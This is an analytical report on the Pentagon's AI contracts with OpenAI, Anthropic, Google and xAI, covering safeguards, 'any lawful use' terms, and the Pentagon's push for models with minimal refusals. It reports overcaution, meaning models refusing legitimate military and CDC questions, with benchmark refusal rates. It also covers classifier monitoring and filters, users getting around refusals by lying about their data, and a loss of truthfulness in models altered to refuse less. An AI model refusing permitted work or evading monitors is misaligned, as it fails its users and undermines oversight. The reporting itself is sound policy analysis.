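OpenAI's main defense is that it relies on more than contract terms. It said it would deploy only through the cloud, keep "full discretion" over its safeguards, and involve its own cleared staff. It said other AI companies had weakened their safeguards for national security customers and relied mostly on usage policies, which fairly describes Anthropic's arrangement for Claude Gov.

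Cloud deployment means that the model runs in a data center rather than on an "edge" device, such as a computer inside a drone. This would keep OpenAI's model out of a weapon that has to operate without a connection. But OpenAI overstated the protection when it said its deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons because they require edge deployment. A model in a data center could choose targets and send them to drones over a radio link without human approval. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* noted that cloud networks can run automated decision systems, though they are easier to cut off if something goes wrong. Cloud deployment also doesn't stop the Pentagon from using a model to draw up target lists for officers.

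Cloud hosting does not automatically give the vendor control either. On March 17, OpenAI announced that it would sell its models to defense agencies through Amazon's cloud unit for classified and unclassified work. Sriram reported for Reuters that the arrangement lets OpenAI support its Pentagon deal. Claude also ran on Amazon's servers, but Anthropic had no access to it there. OpenAI has more control than Anthropic had only if its own staff can operate and update the safeguards on those servers.

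OpenAI calls these safeguards its "safety stack". They include classifiers, which are programs that monitor how people use the model. OpenAI also said it would not supply models without safety training. A filter that blocks a request can prevent misuse, whereas a contract usually provides a remedy afterward. The filter works best when the request itself reveals the purpose, as when an analyst asks for a plan to follow a named American journalist.

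Many requests reveal much less. Amodei argued in his memo that a model lacks the information to determine whether a human will approve its output, whether the people in a dataset are Americans, or whether someone bought the data. A user can often get around a refusal by lying about the data. Amodei runs a competing company, but his point is sound and also applies to filters, though it has exceptions. For example, coordinates in Chicago would show that location records came from an American city. But the military might need the same records to plan an evacuation, so the filter would have to infer the purpose, and a military customer will not put up with many mistakes.

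OpenAI's engineers with security clearances could learn things that a filter misses. The February 27 contract obtained by The Intercept provides for OpenAI engineers to help government employees install and use the system. OpenAI can place these engineers in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations. The engineers would probably see much more of how the military uses the model than Anthropic could.

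The engineers' job, however, is to make the model useful to a command, so they are poorly placed to object to how the command uses it. Secrecy rules would also limit what they could tell colleagues without clearance. OpenAI also promised to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop", but did not say they could block a use. Altman told employees in an all-hands meeting that week, "You do not get to make operational decisions."

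The same contract contains a section titled "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. It might give OpenAI strong inspection rights, or only describe the Pentagon's supervision of its own users. The documents released so far on Google and xAI contain no such section, but the comparison means little because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts. The government also redacted a section on models for national security work. An earlier draft of that section called for "minimal refusal rates", wording that OpenAI says it rejected.

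### Whether technical safeguards can replace contractual limits

In his memo, Amodei dismissed safeguards of this kind as "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". The percentages are rhetorical. He apparently wrote the memo within hours of the deal, before the surveillance amendment, and later apologized "for the tone", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's own limits prohibited the two uses more clearly but had no technical enforcement.

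Tillipman argues that the safety stack could prevent a prohibited use as someone attempts it. Under an ordinary federal contract, a vendor that objects must usually keep working and seek money later. If the OpenAI deal is an "other transaction", like the July 2025 agreements, the company has only the remedies it negotiated. OpenAI said it could terminate the contract after a violation, but by then the Pentagon would already have used the model in a prohibited way.

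But the safeguards themselves need contractual protection. If a filter blocks a lawful task, the Pentagon can cite its right to use the system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI can cite its "full discretion" over the safety stack, but that phrase comes from its description of the deal, not from the contract wording it published. Hegseth's January strategy and Trump's June memorandum both favor the Pentagon's position. Unless the unpublished terms give OpenAI the final decision, it will be able to keep its filters only as long as the Pentagon accepts them.

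Altman told employees that he hoped having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. OpenAI's ability to keep its safeguards would then depend on having better models than a less restrictive rival.

EFF argues that technical assurances and secret agreements have never been enough to restrain surveillance agencies. That seems right when the Pentagon itself wants to do something and its lawyers have approved it, because officials can press the company to change the filter. Technical safeguards are more useful against an individual who exceeds their orders or doesn't realize that a task breaks the rules. A contractual ban does less to stop such individuals, but it gives the vendor firmer grounds to resist an official request.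 A vendor that wants to prevent both kinds of misuse needs an explicit prohibition and the right to enforce it technically.

OpenAI publicly relied on its safeguards before it had settled their terms. On February 28, it said it was "confident" that the Pentagon could not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On March 4, its head of US national security policy, Connie LaRossa, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder. The technical questions and specific uses were supposed to be resolved during a three-month implementation period. Altman described the deal as "definitely rushed" and told employees that the announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

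### OpenAI's principles of July 2026

OpenAI published broader principles for national security work on July 8 in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). According to a summary by NeuronFeed, the principles repeat the three red lines and apply to the existing Pentagon agreement. The summary describes the third red line as a ban on high-stakes automated decisions "without human oversight". That would go further than the February contract, which limits such decisions only where another rule already requires human approval.

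However, the principles are OpenAI's own policy and do not bind the Pentagon unless the contract incorporates them. OpenAI could apply them through its filters, if it has the right to keep those filters in place, or by refusing to supply later models. It could also revise them without the Pentagon's consent, as it did with its military ban in 2024.

OpenAI acknowledged in the principles that giving any government powerful AI "risks concentrating power" and that the company "is not elected and is not a government oversight body". On August 18 it launched an initiative to give democratic oversight bodies the expertise and tools to examine how governments use AI for national security (OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*). To check the Pentagon agreement, those bodies would also need access to the redacted terms and to records of how the military uses the models.

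## The Pentagon's request for models that rarely refuse

An "any lawful use" clause permits the Pentagon to use a model for a task, but the model may still refuse. In early 2026 the Pentagon also tried to reduce refusals. The Intercept obtained a contract document under which OpenAI would test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The Pentagon defined these as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

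OpenAI had to deliver a model with minimal refusals, so a model that refused half of officers' requests would be a faulty product, and the Pentagon would have grounds to reject it. Under a usage clause, a vendor that grants "any lawful use" has kept its promise even if its model refuses that often.

The definition is also broader than Hegseth's clause because it is not limited to lawful requests. A model that agrees to help plan the killing of prisoners would have a lower refusal rate than one that refuses. The drafters were probably thinking of ordinary military questions, but the released wording does not specify which refusals OpenAI should keep.

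### Whether OpenAI accepted the words

The clause appears in amendment P00003 to OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. OpenAI and the government recorded their agreement to an expanded P00003 in a separate document signed on February 6, 2026. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final contracts only, and none of the pages it received is marked as a draft.

A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to Michael, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the real contract. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to send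 the "correct document", but gave no definite date.

OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the words in an earlier draft and agreed to remove them after OpenAI rejected them. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had "never agreed" to such language. The Pentagon's spokesperson said only that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI, which does not rule out an earlier contract containing it that has since been replaced.

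OpenAI's account is plausible, since two versions of an amendment can carry the same number and a records office can release the wrong one. But OpenAI and the Pentagon both have reasons to downplay the clause, and either could help settle the matter by publishing the final text. The Intercept isn't neutral either, since it has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024. Still, neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon disputes the document's wording. The Pentagon evidently asked for a model that rarely refuses, and it is unclear what OpenAI promised instead.

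The government redacted the matching section of the February 27 agreement for classified networks, so OpenAI may still have to give the Pentagon a model that refuses less often, under a definition the public cannot read.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards on the model being used". Her reading goes further than the request's wording, because a model that rarely refuses can still run behind filters. OpenAI says its signed terms let it keep such filters, but they would have to catch what the model no longer refuses. Khlaaf also objects to companies choosing the guardrails for military use, because she considers those decisions the state's obligation.

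### Claude Gov and the refusals at the CDC

Anthropic had reduced its safeguards for the Pentagon a year earlier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Claude Gov's monitoring could not block a prompt, that its usage policy was looser than the commercial one, and that its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare existed only in writing.

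Anthropic made these changes well before Hegseth threatened it, apparently as a routine accommodation for a large customer. In August 2025 it also announced an agreement with the General Services Administration to offer the resulting models, Claude Gov, to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts.

Judge Lin attributed the 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to the agency's use of the commercial version of Claude, which implies that Claude Gov would have answered at least some of the prompts. It is unclear what the CDC asked, but a reasonable guess is that its staff had routine questions about dangerous pathogens, and the model treated the staff as it would a stranger asking how to make a biological weapon.

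Government lawyers brought up the incident repeatedly, and the two courts drew different conclusions from refusals of this kind. The incident supports the Pentagon's general complaint, because a public agency with a legitimate purpose could not get answers from a tool it had been given. The problem also took time to fix. During the negotiations that began in December 2025, Anthropic told the Pentagon in an email that it was "now almost resolved". But the CDC had the wrong version of the model, and Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic handled the problem. Anthropic also testified that, apart from the dispute over usage limits, its government customers had only praised Claude's performance.

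Michael objected to more than a few refused prompts. In a CNBC interview after Anthropic sued, he complained of "a different policy preference that is baked into the model" through what he called its constitution and its soul, according to BroBible's *Defense Department Official Lays Waste To Claude AI As Supply Chain Risk*. The constitution is Anthropic's document setting out the values it trains into Claude. Meeting this objection would have required a different model, not just the removal of the usage policy.

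### The military versions of ChatGPT and Grok

The Pentagon added two such models, ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok, to GenAI.mil on August 31, 2026. Both had clearance for sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). By then, military staff were also using other vendors' models on classified networks. In September, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work once done with Claude had moved to those models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

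Public descriptions of the models Vincent calls "military-tuned" are mostly about security and office work. The Department of War announced ChatGPT Mil as "tailored to warfighter needs" and listed planning, policy, logistics and administration among its uses, but did not mention refusals. A defense official said in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that engineers had built the product to be separate from the commercial model because of the sensitive data it would handle. A former official said that when such models are tested, the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the computing environment and the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

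OpenAI had hinted at the model's behavior in February, when *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promised safeguards "at the model and platform level" that would support "all lawful uses". So ChatGPT Mil has some safeguards, but the Pentagon can fairly call it a fault if the model refuses a lawful request.

Michael said that military users of Maven, Palantir's targeting and intelligence software, liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. He led the dispute with Anthropic, so he is hardly a neutral source. One official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that twenty minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents or use the model inside an email inbox, and did not mention refusals.

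### How often models refuse military questions

The best evidence on refusals comes from EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds models for the military and so would benefit from showing that ordinary ones don't work. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates et al., 2026) tested 31 public models and three of the company's own. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the 221 test questions without AI, choosing ones that soldiers commonly ask and that a model was likely to refuse. A program searched each response for phrases such as "I can't", and another model then judged whether the response was a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance.

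| Public model | Answered | Refused outright |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% |

Most of the remaining responses were evasive or blank. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned nothing for 12.8% of the questions, probably because a filter outside the model blocked them.

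All six OpenAI models in the test refused at least 87% of the questions, while the two Claude models refused fewer than half. That would help explain why the Pentagon asked OpenAI in particular for fewer refusals. It also seems at odds with the exclusion of Anthropic, since the Pentagon gave much of Claude's work to a company whose public models refused far more often. However, the comparison doesn't cover the government versions. Users of ChatGPT on Maven probably wouldn't prefer it if it refused 95% of military questions, so either the military version refuses much less or they rarely ask it questions like these.

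The veterans picked questions that were likely to be refused, so these percentages are not typical refusal rates. Wording also affects how often models refuse. On 1,500 variations that other AI models wrote from the same questions, GPT-5.2 refused 80.5% and Claude 4.5 Opus 29.3%. EdgeRunner keeps the veterans' questions private for security reasons, so outsiders cannot judge whether every one was legitimate. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

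A label like "military-tuned" is a poor guide to how often a model refuses. EdgeRunner had trained one of its models for military work, starting from a free OpenAI model. The OpenAI model refused 97.0% of the questions, and the military version refused 96.7%.

In *ARMOR 2025*, Virginia Tech researchers Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) found almost no refusals when they gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. In one question, the model had to choose the correct legal limit for an attack likely to kill 15 civilians. The highest refusal rate was 1.7%. DeepSeek R1, the public model that most often answered EdgeRunner's questions, refused some questions in nine of the twelve subject categories.

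The two results are compatible because the questions were so different. Johns and colleagues had models pick the right rule from three options, and they removed violent wording to avoid setting off safety filters. Terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" still seemed to trigger some of the remaining refusals. A model may therefore readily explain the rules for an attack but refuse to help with one.

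Wrong answers were a bigger problem than refusals in this test. Even the best models, which scored 95.4%, got roughly one question in twenty wrong, and the worst scored 81.1%. Officers know to look elsewhere when a model refuses, but they may not notice a confident mistake about how much civilian harm the law permits.

### What fewer refusals cost in accuracy

FitzGerald and colleagues also altered their military model to refuse less and tested it again. The share of the veterans' questions it answered rose from 3.0% to 69.5%. Its scores fell from their starting levels by an average of 2% on ten tests of military knowledge and by 2.3% on general tests. For most users, the increase in answers would outweigh these losses.

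A version that refused even less, answering 93.1% of the questions, scored 14.3% lower on the military tests and 5.6% lower on the general ones. Scores fell by 28% on human resources questions and 24% on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft, but by only 4% on cyber questions. The researchers found no major pattern in the new mistakes. The model reasoned at the same length as before but was wrong more often, which is hard for a user to detect.

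The altered models also became less truthful, which the averages do not show. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the version that answered 69.5% of the questions scored 13.0% worse than the original, and the version that answered 93.1% scored 17.3% worse. This was the closest the researchers came to measuring other safety behavior. They did not test whether the altered models would still refuse a plainly illegal order, which is probably what a commander most needs to know.

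These losses may be smaller for a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which controls its model's training from the start and need not alter a finished one. FitzGerald and colleagues think a military model designed from the beginning to answer such questions could avoid the trade-off, but they have not shown this. They argue that military models should keep many safeguards and that developers should drop only those that stop soldiers from doing their jobs.

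### The soldier's need and the missing tests

The case for models that rarely refuse is strongest when a military user has little time and nobody else to ask. For example, a sergeant planning a convoy might ask how insurgents usually hide roadside bombs. A public chatbot has to be designed for the possibility that a bomber is asking. On a military network, the Pentagon knows who is asking and has trained that person to handle the answer. Refusals designed for anonymous members of the public are a poor fit there, and a vendor that leaves them all in place when it sells to the military is selling a bad product.

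The harm these refusals do is less certain, since neither study measured lost time or casualties. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they do not want to use the GenAI.mil models for combat, so a refusal there will usually delay paperwork. The platform also has models from three vendors, so users can get what the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* calls "a first, second and third opinion", but a unit in the field with a single model on a laptop does not have that option.

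The worry about government-specific versions is that nobody outside can check them. AI companies publish safety tests of their public models, but those results may not hold once a developer has changed how a model responds to dangerous requests. In EdgeRunner's small-scale experiment, the altered model scored lower on TruthfulQA than the original. The Pentagon tests models before it uses them, and it probably knows its own needs better than an outside evaluator. But it doesn't publish the results, and Hegseth has told it to field new models within 30 days of their public release.

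A better contract requirement would replace "minimal refusal rates" with two separate targets, a low refusal rate for lawful requests and a high one for unlawful requests. The second rate is difficult to measure because a model often cannot tell from a prompt whether the purpose is legal, but evaluators could still test clear cases, such as an order to kill prisoners. The Pentagon might reasonably worry that publishing the questions would help adversaries find weaknesses, in which case it could publish only the scores or let cleared outsiders inspect both. EdgeRunner already lets any US service member or civil servant request an audit of its private test data.

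## Google from Project Maven to classified AI work

Google first limited its military AI work in 2018, after its employees objected to a Pentagon contract. It dropped the main limits in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for classified work.

### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Google had a contract to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone surveillance footage, partly to help choose targets. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract, and dozens resigned the next month. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, apologized to staff for signing it without ethical guidelines and promised that Google would take no similar work until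 it had some. Fortune (2018) reported that a senior defense official called Maven a "pathfinder" that could lead to further Pentagon work for Google. The company decided not to renew the contract, even though it could lose that later work as well.

In the principles Pichai published on June 7, Google said it would not pursue AI applications for weapons or anything else whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It also ruled out technologies that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", and any whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. Google would pursue other technologies that risked causing harm only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

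Google said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Bergen pointed out in *Google pledges not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* that this left its cloud business free to pursue military contracts.

The weapons exclusion was narrower than it looked. Software that labels objects in drone footage has many uses, so Google could have argued that injury was not Maven's principal purpose. The protesters could have replied that finding targets directly facilitates injury. Google alone decided such questions, and nobody outside the company could enforce the principles, so in practice they depended on whether employees would protest again.

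### The revision of February 2025

On February 4, 2025, Google removed the whole list of excluded applications. The company replaced it with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Google now weighs benefits against risks for every project, including weapons and surveillance projects it would previously have refused whatever the benefits.

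Demis Hassabis, head of the AI lab Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, gave the reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that "there's a global competition taking place for AI leadership". They argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that like-minded companies and governments should build AI that "supports national security". They did not mention the promises they were dropping, according to an AFP report in Fortune (2025).

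These are reasons to do more defense work, but they don't explain why Google had to remove the surveillance exclusion. A democracy can compete for AI leadership without surveillance that violates international norms. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the revision.

Google made this change five months before it signed its July 2025 prototype agreement and eleven months before Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms in the January 2026 strategy. The change was therefore not a response to that strategy.

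Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned over the classified deal, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) that Hassabis later told DeepMind staff the principles had not changed. Turner replied that Hassabis had co-authored the post announcing the changes. Google (2026) also says of its principles that "we updated [them] last year". Hassabis may have meant the test of benefits against risks, which dates from 2018, but that test was not what had kept Google out of weapons.

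### What the classified agreement reportedly allows

The military first used Gemini on unclassified systems. Gemini powered GenAI.mil when the Pentagon launched the platform in December 2025, and Google added AI agents in March 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

Google and the Pentagon reportedly signed the classified agreement on April 27, but neither has published it. The details come mainly from a report by The Information, a technology news site. Sriram noted that Reuters could not verify that report, but Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) and Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed parts of it.

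| Subject | Term | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classified work | The Pentagon gets access to Google's AI through an API | A Pentagon official confirmed the deal, and Google confirmed API access |
| Purposes | "Any lawful government purpose" | The Information's report; an unnamed source confirmed "all lawful use" to Axios |
| Surveillance and weapons | The AI "should not be used for" domestic surveillance on a mass scale or autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control" | The Information's report; Google made a similar public statement |
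| Veto | Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions | The Information's report |
| Safety settings and filters | Google must help adjust them at the government's request | The Information's report |

Turner described the last two terms the same way while he still worked at Google, though he may have relied on the same report. In a July 6 letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no details of its classified AI contracts except that they allowed "lawful operational use" (Warren, 2026). In September, The Intercept was still waiting for the government to release Google's agreement.

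If the reported wording is right, the clause on surveillance and weapons is a statement of intent, since "should not" is weaker than "shall not". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say the clause puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. It is also unclear whether the words about human oversight apply only to weapons. If they apply to surveillance too, the Pentagon could monitor Americans en masse as long as people supervised the work.

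Unlike OpenAI's published weapons limit, the clause mentions "target selection", so it would cover an AI that chose targets for a strike without proper human oversight, even if the AI never controlled a weapon. But Google would have trouble objecting to such use, since the same agreement reportedly denies it a veto.

The clause on filters matters more because it affects Google's technical safeguards as well as its written limits. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal policy group LawAI, reads Google's terms as requiring the company to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful use. OpenAI, by contrast, claims "full discretion" over its safeguards. Bullock also thinks OpenAI obtained some contractual guarantee against domestic surveillance that Google lacks, but he cautions that OpenAI has published only part of its contract and that other parts may weaken that guarantee.

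A duty to adjust "settings and filters" does not clearly include retraining the model, so some of Gemini's trained refusals may remain. The Pentagon has a practical reason to want fewer refusals, since a public version of Gemini refused most of the questions in EdgeRunner's test.

Google's managers reassured staff that the Pentagon was getting only API access, according to Turner. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Ordinary customers' requests go to Google's own servers, where the company can screen them. Turner guesses that Google instead installs servers inside the military's isolated network, in which case it could not see what officers ask through the API. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) reports that Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who left DeepMind in October, also told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon deploys its AI. Google replied that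 it reviews all such contracts under its acceptable use policy and AI principles.

Ethics reviews sometimes stop a sale. Turner credits one with Google's decision to stop bidding for a drone contract. But reviewers can reject a project only if they know its purpose, and under an "any lawful use" agreement the military doesn't have to tell Google when it uses Gemini to plan a strike.

### The letters and resignations of 2026

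Turner began organizing inside DeepMind in February, when he read that Google was close to a classified deal. About 250 colleagues signed his petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Dean joined the employees' court brief supporting Anthropic. In March the New York Times reported, in a passage Turner quotes, that the brief had added to some officials' doubts about Google. Those officials remembered Maven and worried that the company might back out again. Eight years later, the 2018 protests were still weakening the Pentagon's trust in Google, but they delayed the deal at most.

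Turner also wrote a 25-page counterproposal that proposed contract language and a review body. It would have allowed missile defense but ruled out untargeted profiling and targeting without human control. Google could have overruled the review body, but would have had to disclose doing so in a yearly report to its AI staff. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy employees evaluate it, but by Turner's account, they never gave him an answer. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but argues that Google could then have walked away.

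On April 27 more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai in a letter to refuse all classified military work. According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, they argued that Google cannot monitor its AI on an isolated network and would have to rely on the Pentagon's word. The argument about monitoring is strong, but the demand was so broad that it would have excluded classified cyber defense. Turner signed although he thought the letter drew the line in the wrong place.

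Google reportedly signed the deal that same day. An unnamed DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that the letter later reached about a thousand signatures. The researcher also said that many staff did not know about the deal because Google never clearly announced it internally. Management told employees in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the US military.

Several people then left. A Google director, whom Turner identifies as René Mayrhofer of Android security, resigned in June and said management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She wrote to colleagues that "racing to deploy agentic AI in this society" would be a "net evil" (Biddle, 2026,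 *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

The most prominent person to leave was Dean, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons and left in August to found a company with three colleagues (Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026)). Turner credits Dean with honoring the pledge, but acknowledges that no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon deal.

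The only known concession the protesters have won from Google concerns the gagging of former staff. Liguori told the BBC that, in principle, she could never criticize Google in her lifetime. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that her case then helped force the company to reverse its position. The reversal may make later protests easier, but it does not change the contract or the Pentagon's use of Gemini.

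The 2018 protest was larger than the one in 2026, and it had an easier target because Maven was a single contract that Google could let expire. The 2026 agreement covers a general-purpose model across classified networks, and Google's main competitors had already accepted similar terms. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened tech workers' bargaining position. She also said that Google had learned from Maven to restrict internal communication, and had closed many mailing lists and its internal social network.

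### Why Google changed its position

Competition for contracts best explains Google's general direction, because the company was moving back toward military work well before Trump's second term. It dropped a bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract in 2018, which Turner attributes to the principles. By 2021 it wanted part of the replacement program, according to *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts—again* (Carpenter, 2021). That year, Google and Amazon also signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud deal with Israel that bars both companies from denying services to particular government bodies. Google had therefore given up a similar kind of control over a government customer years before Hegseth demanded it.

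Government pressure is a weaker explanation for the 2025 revision. Pichai attended Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier and may have wanted to please the new administration, but the reporting describes no government request for the change.

By April 2026 the pressure was much clearer, although no threat against Google itself had been reported. Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing the same standard and had set a July deadline for writing that standard into contracts. Turner had warned senior colleagues that Google would probably give in because it had many government contracts and was exposed to antitrust cases. OpenAI and xAI had also signed by then, so if Google had refused, it would have lost classified work while the Pentagon still had other suppliers.

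Google attributes its shift to a changed view of national security. Its executives may sincerely hold that view, but the explanation is hard to test because commercial interest would have led to the same decisions. The terms of the 2026 agreement offer some evidence, since a company that wanted to help democracies while keeping firm limits would have sought enforceable ones. Google apparently accepted weaker limits on domestic surveillance than OpenAI had obtained in March. It may have asked for stronger ones and failed, but it has not said so publicly.

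Weaker staff leverage explains why Google could go ahead, though not why it wanted to. But employees may have had more power in 2026 than the outcome suggests. Axios reported in August that Google's flagship model was months late and that several top researchers had left for competitors, so losing a few more would have hurt the company. Turner had planned around this leverage, because he thought Google would ignore a hundred ordinary engineers quitting but would not ignore Dean. Several senior employees had signaled that they would back Dean in confronting Pichai. Turner would have expected a threat by Dean to leave to win at least one binding limit, so he believes Dean never made one before the deal.

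## xAI and the companies brought in to replace Anthropic

Hegseth already had another vendor for classified work when he gave Amodei his ultimatum on February 24, 2026. The day before, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had signed an agreement to put Grok on classified systems. xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard that Anthropic was refusing. Officials still admitted that replacing Claude, until then the only model on those systems, would be very difficult.

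### xAI's terms and Grok's safeguards

Hegseth had announced on January 12 that Grok would be available on Pentagon networks, including classified ones. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that by mid-February xAI had told the Pentagon it accepted "all lawful use" at any classification level. The agreement is not public, and press accounts of it mention no exception for surveillance or weapons. xAI also bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI was the only one of its main rivals to take part, and its bid was limited to turning voice commands into digital instructions.

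When xAI signed, its safety policy was the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, last updated on December 30, 2025 (xAI (2025)). The framework covers "significant risks, including catastrophic risks", in two categories: malicious use, where people use a model to cause serious harm, and loss of control, where a model escapes its developer's control. An army's lawful use of Grok to pick targets fits neither category well, so xAI could probably accept the Pentagon's terms without breaking its own policy. In a June 2026 revision, xAI (2026) recognized that severe harms may affect "fundamental rights", which comes closer to the concern about mass surveillance.

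xAI drew criticism in July 2025, the month it won its prototype agreement, for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025). Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) described the chatbot as noted for a partisan, "even Nazi," slant and for creating sexually explicit images of children. These failures involved the public product, and the military version may behave differently. But they are evidence of how well xAI controls its models, which matters to the Pentagon because it had complained that Claude was unpredictable.

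xAI has since published more. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated April 7, covers malicious use and loss of control, and also assesses whether the model could help with cyberattacks, manipulation, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It appeared six weeks after the classified deal. It is unclear whether the Pentagon asked for such an assessment before signing, or whether its own tests found the faults that critics had described.

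xAI accepted the clause, but the public Grok 4 refused as often as Claude 4.5 Opus in EdgeRunner's test of military questions. xAI had given the Pentagon broad permission to use a model that might still turn down many lawful requests.

By February, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems, Axios reported. One person familiar with the talks said the change hardly mattered there because people would be using the models to make PowerPoint slides. Officials then insisted on the same terms for classified work, where they matter a great deal.

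### The eight companies of May 1

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, Reflection and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. The companies would deploy their AI on the Pentagon's secret and most highly classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The announcement first listed seven companies, and Oracle joined hours later. Some of the eight were already under contract and others were still settling details, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026). The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or what it was paying.

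The eight signatures make Anthropic look more isolated than it was, because most of the companies that signed do not compete directly with it. In June the Pentagon was testing models from only three developers, OpenAI, Google and xAI, to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly supply the approved servers that run other companies' models, though Amazon and Microsoft also develop their own. Oracle (2026) described its agreement as covering "lawful use". The agreement removes any objection Oracle itself might raise, but it cannot waive the limits set by a developer whose model Oracle hosts. Amazon hosted Claude for years while Anthropic's restrictions applied. To get unrestricted use of a hosted model, the Pentagon needs permission from both the developer and the cloud provider.

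Nvidia is best known for chips, which run whatever software the owner loads, so it is further removed from any particular use. The Intercept cites an August New York Times report on fully autonomous drones guided by software running on Nvidia chips. Nvidia also publishes AI models, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the Pentagon wanted those, the chips or both.

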